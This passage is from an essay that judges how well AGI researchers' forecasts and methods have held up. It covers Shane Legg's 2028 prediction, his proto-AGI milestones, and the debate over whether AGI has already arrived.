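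Neither design has led to a system that can do nearly as many things as a large language model, so the reviewers and funders who doubted these methods look right so far. The accusers can answer that neither project ever had a hundredth of the money, and that neural networks also looked like a failure in 1975. Both points are true, so we can't rule the designs out. Some of Wang's ideas may turn out to be useful, since NARS is meant to go on learning for as long as it runs, which today's models still do poorly. But supporters of cold fusion could also ask for more time. By 1995, neural networks were among the best methods for at least one practical task, which is not yet true of these designs.

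The rebels were right to care about the goal, but other people reached it, or came close, by a method the rebels hadn't chosen, as happened with Weber and gravitational waves.

### Whether they were right about the timing

Legg's 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 is the AGI community's best-known forecast. In 2011 he also gave a 10% chance by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050, and he told TIME in 2023 that he hadn't changed his mind. Ray Kurzweil's argument, which first persuaded him, rested on the steady growth of computing power. This argument has held up better than the belief of many in the AGI community that the main obstacle was a missing theory of the mind.

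Legg has kept the same date for a quarter of a century, which could be a sign of a closed mind, but he also made predictions that people could check sooner. At the end of 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Gato, a single network from his own company, probably came closest. It could play video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it couldn't hear, and it appeared in 2022, more than two years after his deadline.

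He also thought that human-level intelligence would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived and carry its understanding from one to another. GPT-6 Astra came near to this in 2026 when it succeeded at unfamiliar games without instructions, although those games use simple coloured grids and Legg seems to have had something richer in mind.

The forecast can't be scored before the end of 2028, and even then the result will settle less than people expect, because a 50% forecast can't be badly wrong. If AGI arrives in time, Legg will have given that outcome five times the probability that a sceptic who said 10% did, which is good evidence for his judgement. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given that outcome 90% and Legg 50%, so the evidence will favour the sceptic by less than two to one.

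The wider AGI community made a stronger commitment in its 2007 book, where it aimed for general intelligence "in the short term". Most people would not call the nineteen years since then the short term, and that was certainly too long for anyone who invested in the AGI companies of that period. Still, most AI researchers made a larger error in the other direction. In 2016 they predicted that machines would be able to do every task by 2061, a date far fewer people would defend now.

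People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. OpenAI's president has welcomed everyone to the AGI era, and four academics have argued in Nature that general intelligence is here by reasonable standards. If they are right, Legg's predicted date was, if anything, too late. By the 2016 survey's definition they are wrong, because no machine can rewire a house. Legg has not claimed that his prediction has come true. In November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance that what he calls "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, so he presumably did not think it was already here.
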